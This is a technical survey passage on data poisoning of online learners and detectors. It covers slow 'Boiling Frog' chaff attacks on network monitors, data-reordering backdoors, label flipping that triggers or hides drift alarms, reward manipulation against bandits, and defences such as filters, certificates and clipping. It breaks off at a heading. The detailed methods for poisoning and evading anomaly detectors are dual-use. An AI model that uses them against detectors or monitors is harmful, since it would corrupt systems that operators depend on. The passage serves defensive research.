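Suppose a defender monitors a feature that is normally distributed in clean data, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker adds 0.25 to every example. A test that flags each example with a value above 3.09 flags one clean example in 1,000 and one shifted example in 444, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack.

A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total S instead:

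Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.125)

The cumulative test raises an alarm when S passes a limit. The constant 0.125 is half the shift that the defender wants to detect. Clean examples lower S by 0.125 on average, so it keeps returning to zero, while shifted examples raise it by the same amount on average. The table gives the average number of shifted examples before an alarm, with the two tests set to raise false alarms equally often. The cumulative test's figures use a standard approximation.

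| False alarms on clean data | Per-example test | Cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 examples | 444 | 83 |
| One per 100,000 examples | 33,700 | 226 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer slows the per-example test by a factor of 76 and the cumulative test by a factor of less than 3. For a single decision at the end of a fixed period, with a 1% chance of each kind of error, a test of the average value needs 347 examples, while a test that counts values above 3.09 needs about 22,000.

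When an attacker moves the averaging learner in a single jump, the per-example test catches it immediately. That test would probably miss the attacker who adds 0.5 to each of 69 examples, but the cumulative test would catch this attacker after about 35 examples if it is allowed one false alarm every 1,000 examples. If it is allowed only one every 100,000, it needs about 82 examples, and by then the attack is over. A test on the average of the 199 examples altered in the one-shot attack would detect that attack 88% of the time, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

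All of this assumes that the defender knows the clean average and that it stays constant, since natural drift would set off the same alarm. The defender also has to choose what to add up, and an attack like that of Pang and colleagues need not shift the average of any monitored feature. An attacker can also design the data to evade the detector. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026), an attacker who knows the true system alters its recorded states one after another to degrade the resulting controller without being detected.

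### Changing only the order

The data-ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues change no examples, so they score zero on the first three rows of the cost table. The attacker trains a small stand-in model during the first epoch, ranks the data by the stand-in's loss, and then supplies the data in a harmful order. Shumailov and colleagues try four orders: low loss to high, high to low, and two that alternate between the extremes.

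Moving individual images between batches kept a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 31% or below, compared with 90.5% for normal training. These scores came from the first epoch, when the attacker was only watching, and in almost all later epochs the model did little better than guessing.

Reordering intact batches does much less damage when the data are sampled again in every epoch. It then caused a loss of at most 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 11 to 12 points in the runs that reused the batches collected in the first epoch. Much of the larger loss may therefore come from overfitting to the repeated data rather than from the order of the batches.

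Reordering the batches in the tenth epoch alone still left the model about 3 points less accurate at epoch 100. The attacker can also plant a backdoor by searching for clean images whose combined gradient resembles that of images with a trigger. With full access to the model and a trigger covering 30% of the image, the backdoor worked on 91% of test images, compared with almost 100% when the attacker altered the training data. Without access to the model, it worked on 49 to 68%, depending on the batch size. A trigger of the same strength but with a different pattern, nine white lines, worked on at most 34%, compared with about 10% by chance.

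Tests on individual examples cannot detect these attacks, but other checks could. The backdoor attack repeats some images and leaves out others, so counting how often each image appears would expose it. Sorting by loss produces long runs of easy or hard examples, which a cumulative test on the losses should detect.

The attacker also needs access to part of the training pipeline, such as the storage system or the software that samples the data. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) adds the random number generator as another target. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a defense that derives the order from the data set itself, so that changing a single bit produces a completely different order. This requires a fixed data set, which a stream learner doesn't have. But an attacker on a stream also can't rank examples that haven't arrived yet, and can only delay or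 drop the ones that have.

### Measuring an attack by time

Counting poisoned examples is of little use if the attacker can create them almost for free, as with fake accounts or web pages. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, therefore measure an attack by two lengths of time:

- Earliness runs from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration runs from the first poisoned example to the last.

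Earliness and duration both count the first and last periods, so an attack from March to May on data collected through December has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples. It cannot forge their dates, but it can block a genuine example and resubmit it later.

The temporal aggregation defence trains one classifier per period on the data from the latest n periods and predicts by a vote among the latest k classifiers. An attack with earliness τ can corrupt at most τ of these votes. For an attack with duration τ, the limit is τ + n − 1, because each period's data go into n classifiers. The prediction is provably safe if the correct answer still wins when all the votes that could be corrupted go to its strongest rival.

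Suppose n = 1, k = 24 and all 24 classifiers agree. The prediction is then safe against any attack that started no more than 11 months ago or lasted no more than 11 months. Both limits rise to 12 months if the tie-breaking rule favours the right answer. With n = 12, the limit on duration falls to at most one month, while the limit on start time stays the same.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on sorting 191,939 news headlines from 71 months into 41 categories. A single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.1% of the time. With n = 1 and k = 24, the vote was nearly as accurate, and a sizable share of its predictions were provably safe against attacks that started up to 8 to 11 months early or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Wang and Feizi ran no attacks, so these figures are guaranteed minimums.

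Training on older data lowers accuracy when the subject changes quickly. Training on the latest twelve months of data instead of only the latest month lowered accuracy on world news from 59.0% to 25.6%, but raised it on college news from 42.3% to 57.3%.

Bose and colleagues do not count this as a defence against dynamic attackers, because in their threat model the attacker poisons a stored data set. But the proof holds whatever the poisoned periods contain, including examples chosen in response to each month's model, as long as the clean data stay the same.

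A huge one-day burst of poison is among the attacks that take the least time, and a small shift that lasts for years is among those that take the most. The vote among the 24 classifiers limits the damage from a burst of any size, but an attacker who keeps going for more than a year can corrupt most of the classifiers.

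## Telling a slow attack from natural change

A small shift that lasts for years looks much like concept drift, the natural change that operators retrain their models to follow. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes real drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Either kind can happen suddenly, as when a sensor breaks, or in small steps, which a patient attacker would normally imitate.

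Retraining helps a slow attacker because each new model treats the latest accepted data as normal. Suppose a monitor accepts any weekly average within 5% of the previous week's. An attacker who raises the average by 4% a week never triggers it, and after 26 weeks the average is 2.8 times its original value. A monitor that compares each week with the original average would raise an alarm in the second week, but it would also raise one if honest traffic grew by 8%.

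### A network monitor that retrains every week

The best-known early demonstration is *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). It targeted a detector for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the four directions in which a network's traffic varied most, treated variation in those directions as normal, and flagged any measurement with too much variation outside them. The data came from Abilene, a US research network, with 2,016 measurements a week on each of 54 links.

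The attacker wants to flood one route later without being noticed, so it first adds useless traffic ("chaff") to that route in varying amounts. If two independent flows have variances of 4 and 1, a simpler detector that keeps only one direction treats variation in the first flow as normal. If the attacker adds chaff with a variance above 3 to the second flow, the detector treats variation in that flow as normal instead, and doesn't flag a later flood there.

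On clean data, the Abilene detector missed 4% of floods. A week of chaff doubled this rate when it raised traffic on the poisoned links by an average of 4%, and raised it to 24% when the increase was 10%. In these one-week attacks, the attacker could see the current traffic where it entered the network and added most chaff when traffic was already heavy. In the slow version, which the paper calls "Boiling Frog", the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week and had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

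*ANTIDOTE*, the follow-up paper by Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), explains that the detector removed any anomalies it found in the week's data before retraining on it. This stops a crude attack but not a slow one, because the model checking the data was already trained on the previous week's chaff.

Rubinstein and colleagues' robust alternative replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. If a normally distributed flow has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker adds bursts of size 10 a tenth of the time, the variance rises tenfold but the median absolute deviation rises only about 14%. The new detector also sets its alarm threshold from a distribution with longer tails. They report that poisoning had little effect on it and that it performed about as well as the original on clean data. The protection should weaken if the attacker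 adds traffic most of the time, because the median then moves too.

### How far an attacker can move a detector's centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out exact limits for a simpler detector. It keeps a centre c, accepts any example within a distance r of it, and updates only on accepted examples:

cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + (xₜ − cₜ)/n

This is the averaging learner with η = 1/n. The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious example that now lies outside the radius r. The best poison lies on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that example. Each poisoned example moves the centre by r/n, and the accepted region moves with it, so the next one can lie further out. After i poisoned examples, the centre has moved i/n radii.

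If the detector instead gives equal weight to everything it has ever accepted, the steps shrink to r/(n + i). Their sum is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, so a shift of D radii takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) poisoned examples. With n = 1,000, the attacker needs:

| Shift of the centre, in radii | Fixed memory | Growing memory, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 180 | 197 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,718 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 19,086 |
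| 5 | 5,000 | 147,413 |

Only the first row applies to the attacks that Kloft and Laskov tested, and there growing memory adds little protection. They measured how far 20 types of web exploit lay outside a detector trained on real web requests, and found distances of 0.06 to 0.18 radii. At that scale, the attacker needs less than 10% more poison when memory grows, while the detector becomes slower and slower to follow natural change.

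So far the attacker has supplied every example. Now suppose it supplies only a share ν of them, while the clean examples average out to the original centre. When the centre is D radii away from there, the poison pushes it outwards with strength ν and the clean data pull it back with strength (1 − ν)D. The two balance at

D = ν/(1 − ν).

However long the attack lasts, the expected shift never exceeds this value. An attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.11 radii. (In the earlier example, where no value could exceed 1, the same share moved the average by only 0.10. The limit here is looser because the accepted region moves with the centre.)

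This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting clean examples. In practice, the moving region leaves some of them behind, and every rejected clean example weakens the pull back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second rule: if the share of clean examples rejected exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. Rejections below the cap can remove up to a fraction α of the pull and can also tilt the remaining clean data by up to α in the attacker's favour. The limit becomes

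D = (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

| Attacker's share of traffic | No clean examples rejected | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.140 |
| 15% | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.207 |

By the simpler formula, the 20 exploits would require between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov simulated one of the hardest, for which the formula gives 15.2%, and stopped the updates if false alarms exceeded 0.5%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Generating 15% of the traffic might take only a handful of requests an hour on a quiet website, but it would be expensive on a busy one.

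The guarantee depends on a clean start and a fixed radius. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) warn that a detector that also learned its radius would be open to attacks on the radius. The false-alarm rule requires the operator to know which rejected examples were clean. A genuine change in traffic also causes rejections, so the rule can stop the updates just when the detector needs them.

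### Detectors in industrial plants

Operators of factories and waterworks use neural networks to check whether sensor readings fit together. The network compresses recent readings, reconstructs them, and raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the original readings. These networks need retraining because drift in a plant can make an old detector useless.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who controls a sensor and wants to report a false value later, for example a low water level while a tank overflows. The detector retrains only on readings that raised no alarm. The simpler of the two attacks starts from a normal signal and moves halfway towards the planned false one. If this raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step; otherwise the detector retrains on the altered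 signal and the attacker continues from there. The other attack computes gradients through the training process.

The simple attack and the gradient attack were both tested on data from SWaT, a small-scale water treatment plant in Singapore, with seven planned false signals and four lengths of the window that the model reads. The simple attack succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations, using 1 to 39 poisoned sequences. The gradient attack succeeded in 20, although it had usually been stronger on artificial signals. Longer windows generally required more poisoned sequences. With a window of two readings, 11 or fewer were enough for each of the seven signals.

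These tests probably overstate the danger. The attacker knew the model completely, each detector monitored only three or four signals, and the data were recorded, so the false readings could not affect the plant's behavior. In a working plant, the controller responds to what the sensors report, which can make the poison more visible. Kravchik and colleagues also note that a very long attack may fail because the plant drifts naturally in the meantime and the earlier poison loses its effect.

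### Attacking the drift detector itself

Many streaming systems retrain only when a drift detector signals a change. One family of detectors monitors the classifier's error rate and treats a rise as a change in the data. Several of these are cumulative tests. Another family uses a statistical test to compare the data in an older window with those in a recent one. A detector typically has two thresholds. At the lower one, the system starts storing recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. At the higher one, the new classifier replaces the old one.

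An attacker can exploit a drift detector by triggering a false alarm. Suppose a classifier is normally wrong 10% of the time, and the detector raises an alarm when the error rate over the latest 1,000 examples is three standard errors too high, at about 12.8%. Flipping 3.6% of the labels raises the average error rate to that level. When the alarm goes off, the system discards a good classifier and replaces it with one trained on a small, partly poisoned sample.

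The attacker can also hide real drift. If the true error rate has risen to 15%, the attacker can bring the measured rate back below the threshold by filling about 14% of the window with examples that the old classifier always gets right. In this example, hiding a change takes four times as much poison as faking one, and the attacker has to keep adding it to keep the change hidden.

Korycki and Krawczyk built a detector meant to resist both. It trains a small neural network to reconstruct the stream and tracks the trend in the reconstruction error from batch to batch. To limit the effect of poison, it reduces the influence of extreme examples on each training step and switches off inputs that a built-in noise model flags as corrupted.

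They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples, pairing every detector with the same kind of classifier. One attack flipped the labels of 5 to 25% of examples at random. The other inserted 10 to 100 artificial "concepts", blocks of 250 examples that were consistent with one another but false. The new detector ranked first on every stream under both attacks, and also when only 5 to 30% of the examples had labels. The first addition helped more against flipped labels, and the second helped more against false concepts.

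The size of the advantage is harder to judge because the paper defines its robustness score as a loss, so lower values should be better, but treats higher values as better in its tables. The paper also reports that under false concepts, classifiers paired with the standard detectors ended up worse than random guessing. Even 100 blocks contain only 25,000 examples, at most 2.5% of any stream, so the damage must have lasted long after each block, and the paper does not explain why. Neither attack was optimised or gradual. The design relies on poison being a small and intermittent part of the stream, so a false concept that grew slowly and stayed would probably pass as real drift, just as a gradual shift can get past Hu and Duan's check.

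### What could separate an attack from drift

The shape of a change may not reveal its cause, so a defender needs other evidence. The most useful is often who supplied the data. Natural change should appear among many unrelated users, while poison comes only from accounts the attacker controls. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. An operator can give less weight to reports from new accounts or from accounts that act together. But the Gmail attempts were mass campaigns, and a slow attack from old accounts would be much less likely to appear in such a count.

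Independent measurements of the same thing can also expose an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues assume that their attacker sends real extra traffic instead of false traffic reports, because reports from neighbouring parts of the network would contradict the false ones. But Kravchik and colleagues point out that a plant's spare sensors often share the main sensors' location, protection and supplier, so they guard against faults more than against attackers.

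A third option is to test the model on a small set of examples that the operator has verified. It takes about 360 examples to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. The operator has to verify new examples for every check, because a model that has followed real drift scores worse on old ones.

Finally, the direction of a change can suggest an attack. The web requests in Kloft and Laskov's data varied in roughly 250 independent directions. A shift in a random direction would have only about a sixteenth of its length along the line from the centre to any one exploit, whereas the attacker's shift lies entirely along that line. A defender could therefore keep a collection of known exploits and raise an alarm when the centre moves towards one of them. But real drift is not random, and the collection won't contain new exploits.

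### When no test can work

Let P be the probability distribution of everything the defender observes during some natural drift, and Q the distribution during an attack. For any test at all,

| chance of an alarm under Q − chance of an alarm under P | ≤ the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event.

If the attacker imitates the drift exactly, the right-hand side is zero. A defender who accepts a 1% risk of mistaking that drift for an attack will catch the attack 1% of the time, however much data arrives and whatever test is used. Shinohara and colleagues use the same reasoning in their result on poisoned sensor recordings.

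To imitate natural drift exactly, an attacker must match everything the defender observes, including the verified examples, the other sensors and the records of who sent what. A single source that the attacker can't influence may be enough to make the imitation fail. Exact imitation also limits the attacker to models that some plausible drift would have produced, but this offers little protection if plausible drift includes a change that makes the detector accept an exploit.

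When a slow attack cannot be distinguished from natural change, the defender can only choose how fast the model may change, and slowing the attack slows honest learning by the same factor. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, an attacker with a tenth of the traffic needs about 0.77n examples to move the centre halfway to the attack's limit. After a genuine change small enough for the detector to accept, the centre moves halfway to its new position in about 0.69n examples. Doubling n to slow the attack therefore also doubles the time the detector takes to adapt to the genuine change.

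## Filters and certificates for streaming classifiers

A defender can resist an attack by filtering the examples the learner accepts, or by using clipping or a lower learning rate to limit how far a single update can move the model. The defender can also use averaging to reduce how much any one example counts in the model that people use.

### Four filters

Wang and colleagues analysed four filters for logistic regression trained by online gradient descent. Two of them use the centroid of each class, which is the average of the class's feature vectors. The defender computes the centroids μ₊ and μ₋ in advance from clean data that the attacker cannot alter. Below, μ_y is the centroid for the example's label y.

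| Filter | What it admits |
|---|---|
| Norm | Feature vectors of length at most R |
| Labelling oracle | The same vectors, but an annotator supplies the label |
| Distance to centroid | Vectors of length at most R that lie within τ of μ_y |
| Slab | Vectors of length at most R for which (μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y) lies between −τ and τ |

The slab filter checks an example's position only along the line through the two class centroids, so it can set a tight limit in the direction that separates the classes but sets no limit in directions perpendicular to it.

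### Which targets the attacker can reach

Without its regulariser, the logistic-regression update given earlier is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η yx/(1 + exp(y θₜᵀx)).

The denominator is positive, so every example moves the model in the direction of yx. The attacker can reach a target only if some positively weighted sum of the admitted vectors yx equals the required change.

In the easy case, the filter admits a line segment of vectors that starts at the origin and points in the direction from the current model to the target. The attacker uses the appended examples described earlier to move the model straight towards the target. The easy case always holds for the norm filter. It holds for the centroid filter if τ exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid, and for the slab filter if one of its two slabs contains the origin.

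In the hard case, all the vectors the filter admits lie in a convex region that contains no vector pointing from the initial model to the target, so no number of examples can produce the target. The centroid and slab filters create this case when τ is small and both classes pull the model away from the target.

In the intermediate case, some admitted vectors point in the right direction but the filter excludes the segment near the origin, and the outcome can vary widely. Suppose a model with one weight starts at 0.5, the target is 1 and η = 1. If the attacker can choose any x up to 10, one example with x = 1.63 is enough. If the filter admits only x = 10, the model already agrees with every such example, so the updates are tiny. Wang and colleagues show that the attack then takes at least 8 examples, or at least 551 if the only admitted value is 20. Computing every update gives actual totals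 of about 216 and 1.2 million examples. If the only admitted value is 2.5, the first update overshoots to 1.06 and no later update can bring the model back.

The hard case rules out one target, but the attacker may have others. Suppose annotators label every example correctly by a linear rule with weights w. Every admitted yx then has a positive dot product with w, so the attacker cannot reverse the model, but it can still add weight in an irrelevant direction. If the features are independent and normally distributed, a model with twice as much weight in that direction as along w misclassifies about 35% of inputs.

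### The longest possible step

The update formula also limits what one example can do under the norm filter. The step has length η‖x‖/(1 + exp(yθᵀx)), and yθᵀx is never below −R‖θ‖. No admitted example can therefore move the model further than

ηR/(1 + exp(−R‖θ‖)),

which is always less than ηR. Moving the model a distance D takes more than D/(ηR) examples. With η = 0.01 and R = 1, reversing a model of length 1 takes more than 200. Going straight there takes about 435, because the steps shrink once the model begins to agree with the poison.

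Halving R doubles this minimum, but the filter then rejects every clean example longer than the new limit. If every clean example is longer than R, the learner trains only on poison.

### Results on real data

Wang and colleagues tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on breast cancer records, film reviews, handwritten 1s and 7s, and pictures of bags and sandals. They set each filter to ten levels of strictness, admitting from 10% to 100% of the clean examples. In the semi-online tests, the attacker appended its examples and tried to reverse the classifier.

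The slab filter was the strongest. In theory, it stayed in the hard case even when it admitted 70 to 80% of the clean examples, and attacks mostly failed where they were predicted to fail. The norm filter resisted attacks only when it was very strict, and even then it only slowed them. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate to 1, the same number of poisoned examples got through strict filters that were classed as easy in the theory.

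When the attacker poisoned a tenth of the stream in the fully online tests, the slab filter gave the lowest error on all four data sets. It still kept errors low when the attacker supplied a fifth of the stream. The centroid filter beat the norm filter on every data set except the film reviews. The best filter setting usually admitted 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter filters left the learner too little data.

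Filtering does more harm on other data sets. Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, found that a slab filter kept between 43% and 98% of the clean examples on six data sets. In a small synthetic test with no attack, the filter lowered accuracy on the training data from 76% to 68%. Their own defence adds a second step, which estimates how much each admitted example would change the model and alters those with unusually large influence. Adding this step lowered accuracy further, to 66%.

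Under attack, the second step had mixed results. Nearly all the examples from the appending attack passed the slab filter. With 10% poison, the second step raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 66% to 78% under one learning-rate schedule, but lowered it on banknote data from 76% to 58% under another. The largest gain on digits, from 58% to 92%, was against a different attack, for which almost all the reported accuracies are the same at 5%, 10% and 15% poison. The extra poison can hardly have reached the learner, so the gain is weak evidence that the second step works on poison that passes the filter.

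### Using the model and trusted examples

In *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) used the current model as the filter, rejecting any example whose label the model gave a probability below 0.1. An attack that raised the rate at which an unfiltered digit classifier confused 6s and 9s from 12% to 25% had no effect when the filter was used.

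That attacker did not account for the filter. In two-class logistic regression, the rule lowers the limit on a single step only from ηR to 0.9ηR. A patient attacker could stay just above the threshold, and each step would make the next false example look more plausible. The rule will also make a confident model reject the examples it needs to learn from if the right label for some inputs suddenly changes.

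Their other defence combines two classifiers, with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001, and weights them by their performance on 200 trusted examples. The fast classifier had 92% of the weight before an attack with 17% poison. During the attack the weights gradually reversed, and they returned to normal once the fast classifier had recovered. The combination adapts quickly when there is no attack, but only if someone keeps the trusted examples current. Otherwise, after a real change in the data, the fast classifier would adapt and do worse on the old trusted examples, so the weight would shift to the outdated slow classifier.

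### A bound on every attack

These tests show only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a stated class can do more than a certain amount of damage. Most certificates, including the one for Wang and Feizi's monthly vote, apply to a fixed training set with a limited number of altered examples.

Such certificates do not carry over easily to an endless stream. An attacker who supplies a random tenth of the examples will eventually, by chance, supply 20 in a row. Those 20 can move the estimate of an averaging learner with η = 0.1 from 0 to 88% of the largest value the attacker can send. A limit that holds at every moment must allow for this, so it is almost useless. Some certificates also rely on random noise that is hidden from the attacker, but an attacker who watches the model sees the effect of earlier noise before choosing the next example.

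Bose and colleagues instead bound the long-run average harm. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm done by model θ, and choose any function h of the model whose average stays bounded over time. Then the long-run average harm is at most

max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E h(θ′) − h(θ) ],

where z is the attacker's example and θ′ is the next model. The expectation covers the chance that a clean example arrives instead.

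The proof uses the fact that the changes in h add up to the difference between its last and first values, so their average tends to zero over a long run. Adding them to the harm therefore leaves its long-run average the same, and that average cannot exceed the maximum of the sum. This holds however the attacker chooses z, even in reaction to the model. Every h gives a valid bound, and the defender looks for the h that gives the lowest one. The ideal h is essentially the attacker's value function from dynamic programming. To make the search tractable, Bose and colleagues consider only quadratic functions.

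For example, take the averaging learner with η = 0.1. Suppose the clean examples have mean 0 and variance 1, the attacker supplies a tenth of the stream with values between −3 and 3, and the harm is θ². The best quadratic choice is h = 7.47θ², which gives a limit of 0.23. An attacker who always sends 3 achieves 0.18. One who sends 3 or −3 to match the sign of the current estimate achieves about 0.2.

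| Learning rate | Harm without attack | Harm if the attacker always sends 3 | Certified limit | Examples needed to follow half of a real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.106 | 69 |

No learning rate brings the harm from constantly sending 3 below 0.09, because the poison shifts the average by 0.3.

For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues defend the learner by adding random noise to each update, and they use the certificate to choose the shape of the noise. They report that this worked clearly better than no defence in tests with 20 features. That result is hard to reconcile with their model, which measures harm as a squared distance. Noise with mean zero can only increase the expected value of that harm, and the noise term in their bound only makes the bound larger. One constraint in the printed bound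 also has a sign error that makes it impossible to satisfy.

Their classification result covers linear classifiers trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθᵀx), with a regulariser that keeps the weights bounded. An example adds to the weights only if its margin yθᵀx is at most 1. To keep the problem convex, they relax the 0-or-1 variable for whether an example adds to the weights, allowing any value in between, so the bound remains valid but becomes looser. A wrong answer has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a certified upper bound of 0.4 on the average loss would also limit the error rate to 40%.

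In tests on image features with 1 to 5% poison, three kinds of attack did less harm than the certified bound. In a test on ratings of chatbot answers, poorly chosen learning rates and regularisers raised this bound and made the attacks more harmful. All these models were linear, with about 30 features, and the certificate assumes that the clean data do not drift. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

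### Newer certificates for fixed data

Work on certificates has gone further for fixed training sets than for streams. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value the allowed attacks could produce. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) gives a certificate that is sound but possibly incomplete, meaning it never understates the possible damage but may overstate it. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes the overstatement for unmodified training procedures.

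In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study how many training labels an attacker must change to alter one chosen prediction. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so probably no method is fast on every data set, and they compute upper and lower bounds instead. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) bases its certificates against backdoors on f-divergences, a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are.

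A certificate that covers every possible alteration of a known, finite stream would also cover an attacker who reacts, because whatever the attacker sends is one of those alterations. But on a live stream, the defender doesn't have the clean data yet.

### Clipping and averaging

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit G to length G. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, combine it with a special regulariser and prove that the regret against any fixed model u is at most about

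‖u‖G(√T + k),

where k measures the corruption, for example as the number of altered gradients. This regret uses the true gradients, so unlike the regret of ordinary online gradient descent, it limits the harm from poisoning. They also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in general. In a million steps, about 1,000 altered gradients do not change the order of the bound. With a tenth of the gradients altered, it allows an average excess loss of about 0.1‖u‖G forever.

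Clipping alone does not stop an attacker who reverses gradients without lengthening them. In one of Zhang and Cutkosky's examples, a learner designed to reach distant targets quickly went far off course when 20 of its 400 gradients were reversed. Their regulariser prevents this by penalising large weights. If the learner doesn't know G, the bound gains a term of (‖u‖² + G²)k. In *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (2021), the learner doesn't need to know G because it discards some of the largest gradients, but it does need a limit on the number of outliers.

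After a sudden real change, gradients from clean examples are large too. Suppose the true mean of the averaging learner's data jumps by 10. Without clipping, the learner with η = 0.1 needs 7 examples to move halfway to the new mean. If it clips gradients at 2, it moves by only 0.2 per example and needs 25.

Averaging also slows the response to real changes. If the learner publishes the average of its last 50 estimates, a single false example can move the published value by at most a fiftieth of the example's size, instead of a tenth, but following half of a real change takes 34 examples instead of 7. Lowering the learning rate to 0.02 without averaging has almost exactly the same two effects. Neither method reduces the average shift from an attack that never stops.

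A median would reduce that shift. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the data can move the median of normally distributed data by at most 0.14 standard deviations, however extreme the supplied values. The mean moved by 0.3 in the example above, and would move further if the attacker could send larger values. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) gives a one-pass, low-memory method for data with many features. Its guarantee requires examples drawn independently from one corrupted distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who reacts to the stream. The method needs several passes over the data if the attacker can alter the sample after seeing it. *Online Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) requires a new estimate in every round, but assumes that the attacker controls a fixed minority of the data sources, such as hijacked sensors.

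## Changing the rewards a bandit sees

Unlike a streaming classifier, a bandit determines which data it gets through its choices. In each round it picks one of K options, called arms, and sees a reward for that arm only. For example, a news site that shows each visitor one of ten articles learns whether the visitor clicked on that article, but not whether they would have clicked on another. If an attacker makes an arm look bad, the learner stops choosing it and so stops collecting the rewards that would correct the mistake.

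In a stochastic bandit, each arm i gives random rewards with a fixed mean μᵢ that the learner doesn't know. Researchers usually assume that large deviations from this mean are no more likely than for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Good algorithms have regret of order log T over T rounds.

### Two standard algorithms

Both algorithms record how often they have pulled each arm, Nᵢ, and the arm's average reward so far, μ̂ᵢ.

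Epsilon-greedy picks a random arm with probability εₜ and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average. A common choice is εₜ = cK/t for some constant c, so that it explores each arm about c log T times over T rounds.

The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest index

μ̂ᵢ + 3σ √(log t / Nᵢ).

The second term is a bonus for arms that the learner has rarely tried. It grows slowly while an arm goes untried, so UCB eventually retries every arm, but less and less often.

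### Keeping the other arms' averages low

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sits between the learner and its rewards. The attacker sees which arm the learner pulled and the true reward r, and passes on r − α. In control terms, the state is the list of counts and averages, and the input is α. If the learner pulls arm i, the state changes by

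Nᵢ → Nᵢ + 1, μ̂ᵢ → (Nᵢμ̂ᵢ + r − α) / (Nᵢ + 1),

and the entries for the other arms stay the same. The perturbation cost is the sum of |α| over all rounds. The attacker wants the learner to pull a chosen target arm in T − o(T) rounds, which means that the share of rounds spent on other arms tends to zero.

The attacker has to change rewards less often by lowering those of the other arms than by raising the target's. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in almost every round, so the attacker would have to raise its reward almost every time, whereas pulls of the other arms are rare.

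Let the target be arm K. Whenever UCB pulls another arm i, the attacker of Jun and colleagues uses the smallest α ≥ 0 that makes the new average satisfy

μ̂ᵢ ≤ μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀, where β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) log(π²KN²/(3δ)) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average true reward stays within β(N) of its mean at all times. Even if the target's average is currently too high, it can then fall by at most 2β(N_K). The rule therefore keeps arm i at least Δ₀ below the target until the learner pulls arm i again.

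For that to happen, the bonus has to make up the difference, so 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ) must be greater than Δ₀. This requires

Nᵢ < 9σ² log t / Δ₀².

The resulting theorem holds for T ≥ 2K and δ ≤ ½. With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T times. The attacker changes the reward from each of these pulls by an average of at most the arm's true advantage over the target, plus Δ₀ and an allowance for noise, so the total change is of order log T.

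For epsilon-greedy, the same rule with Δ₀ = 0 keeps the target arm's average reward the highest, so the learner pulls other arms only when it explores. In one simulation with two arms, the learner pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 rounds without the attack.

### A two-arm example

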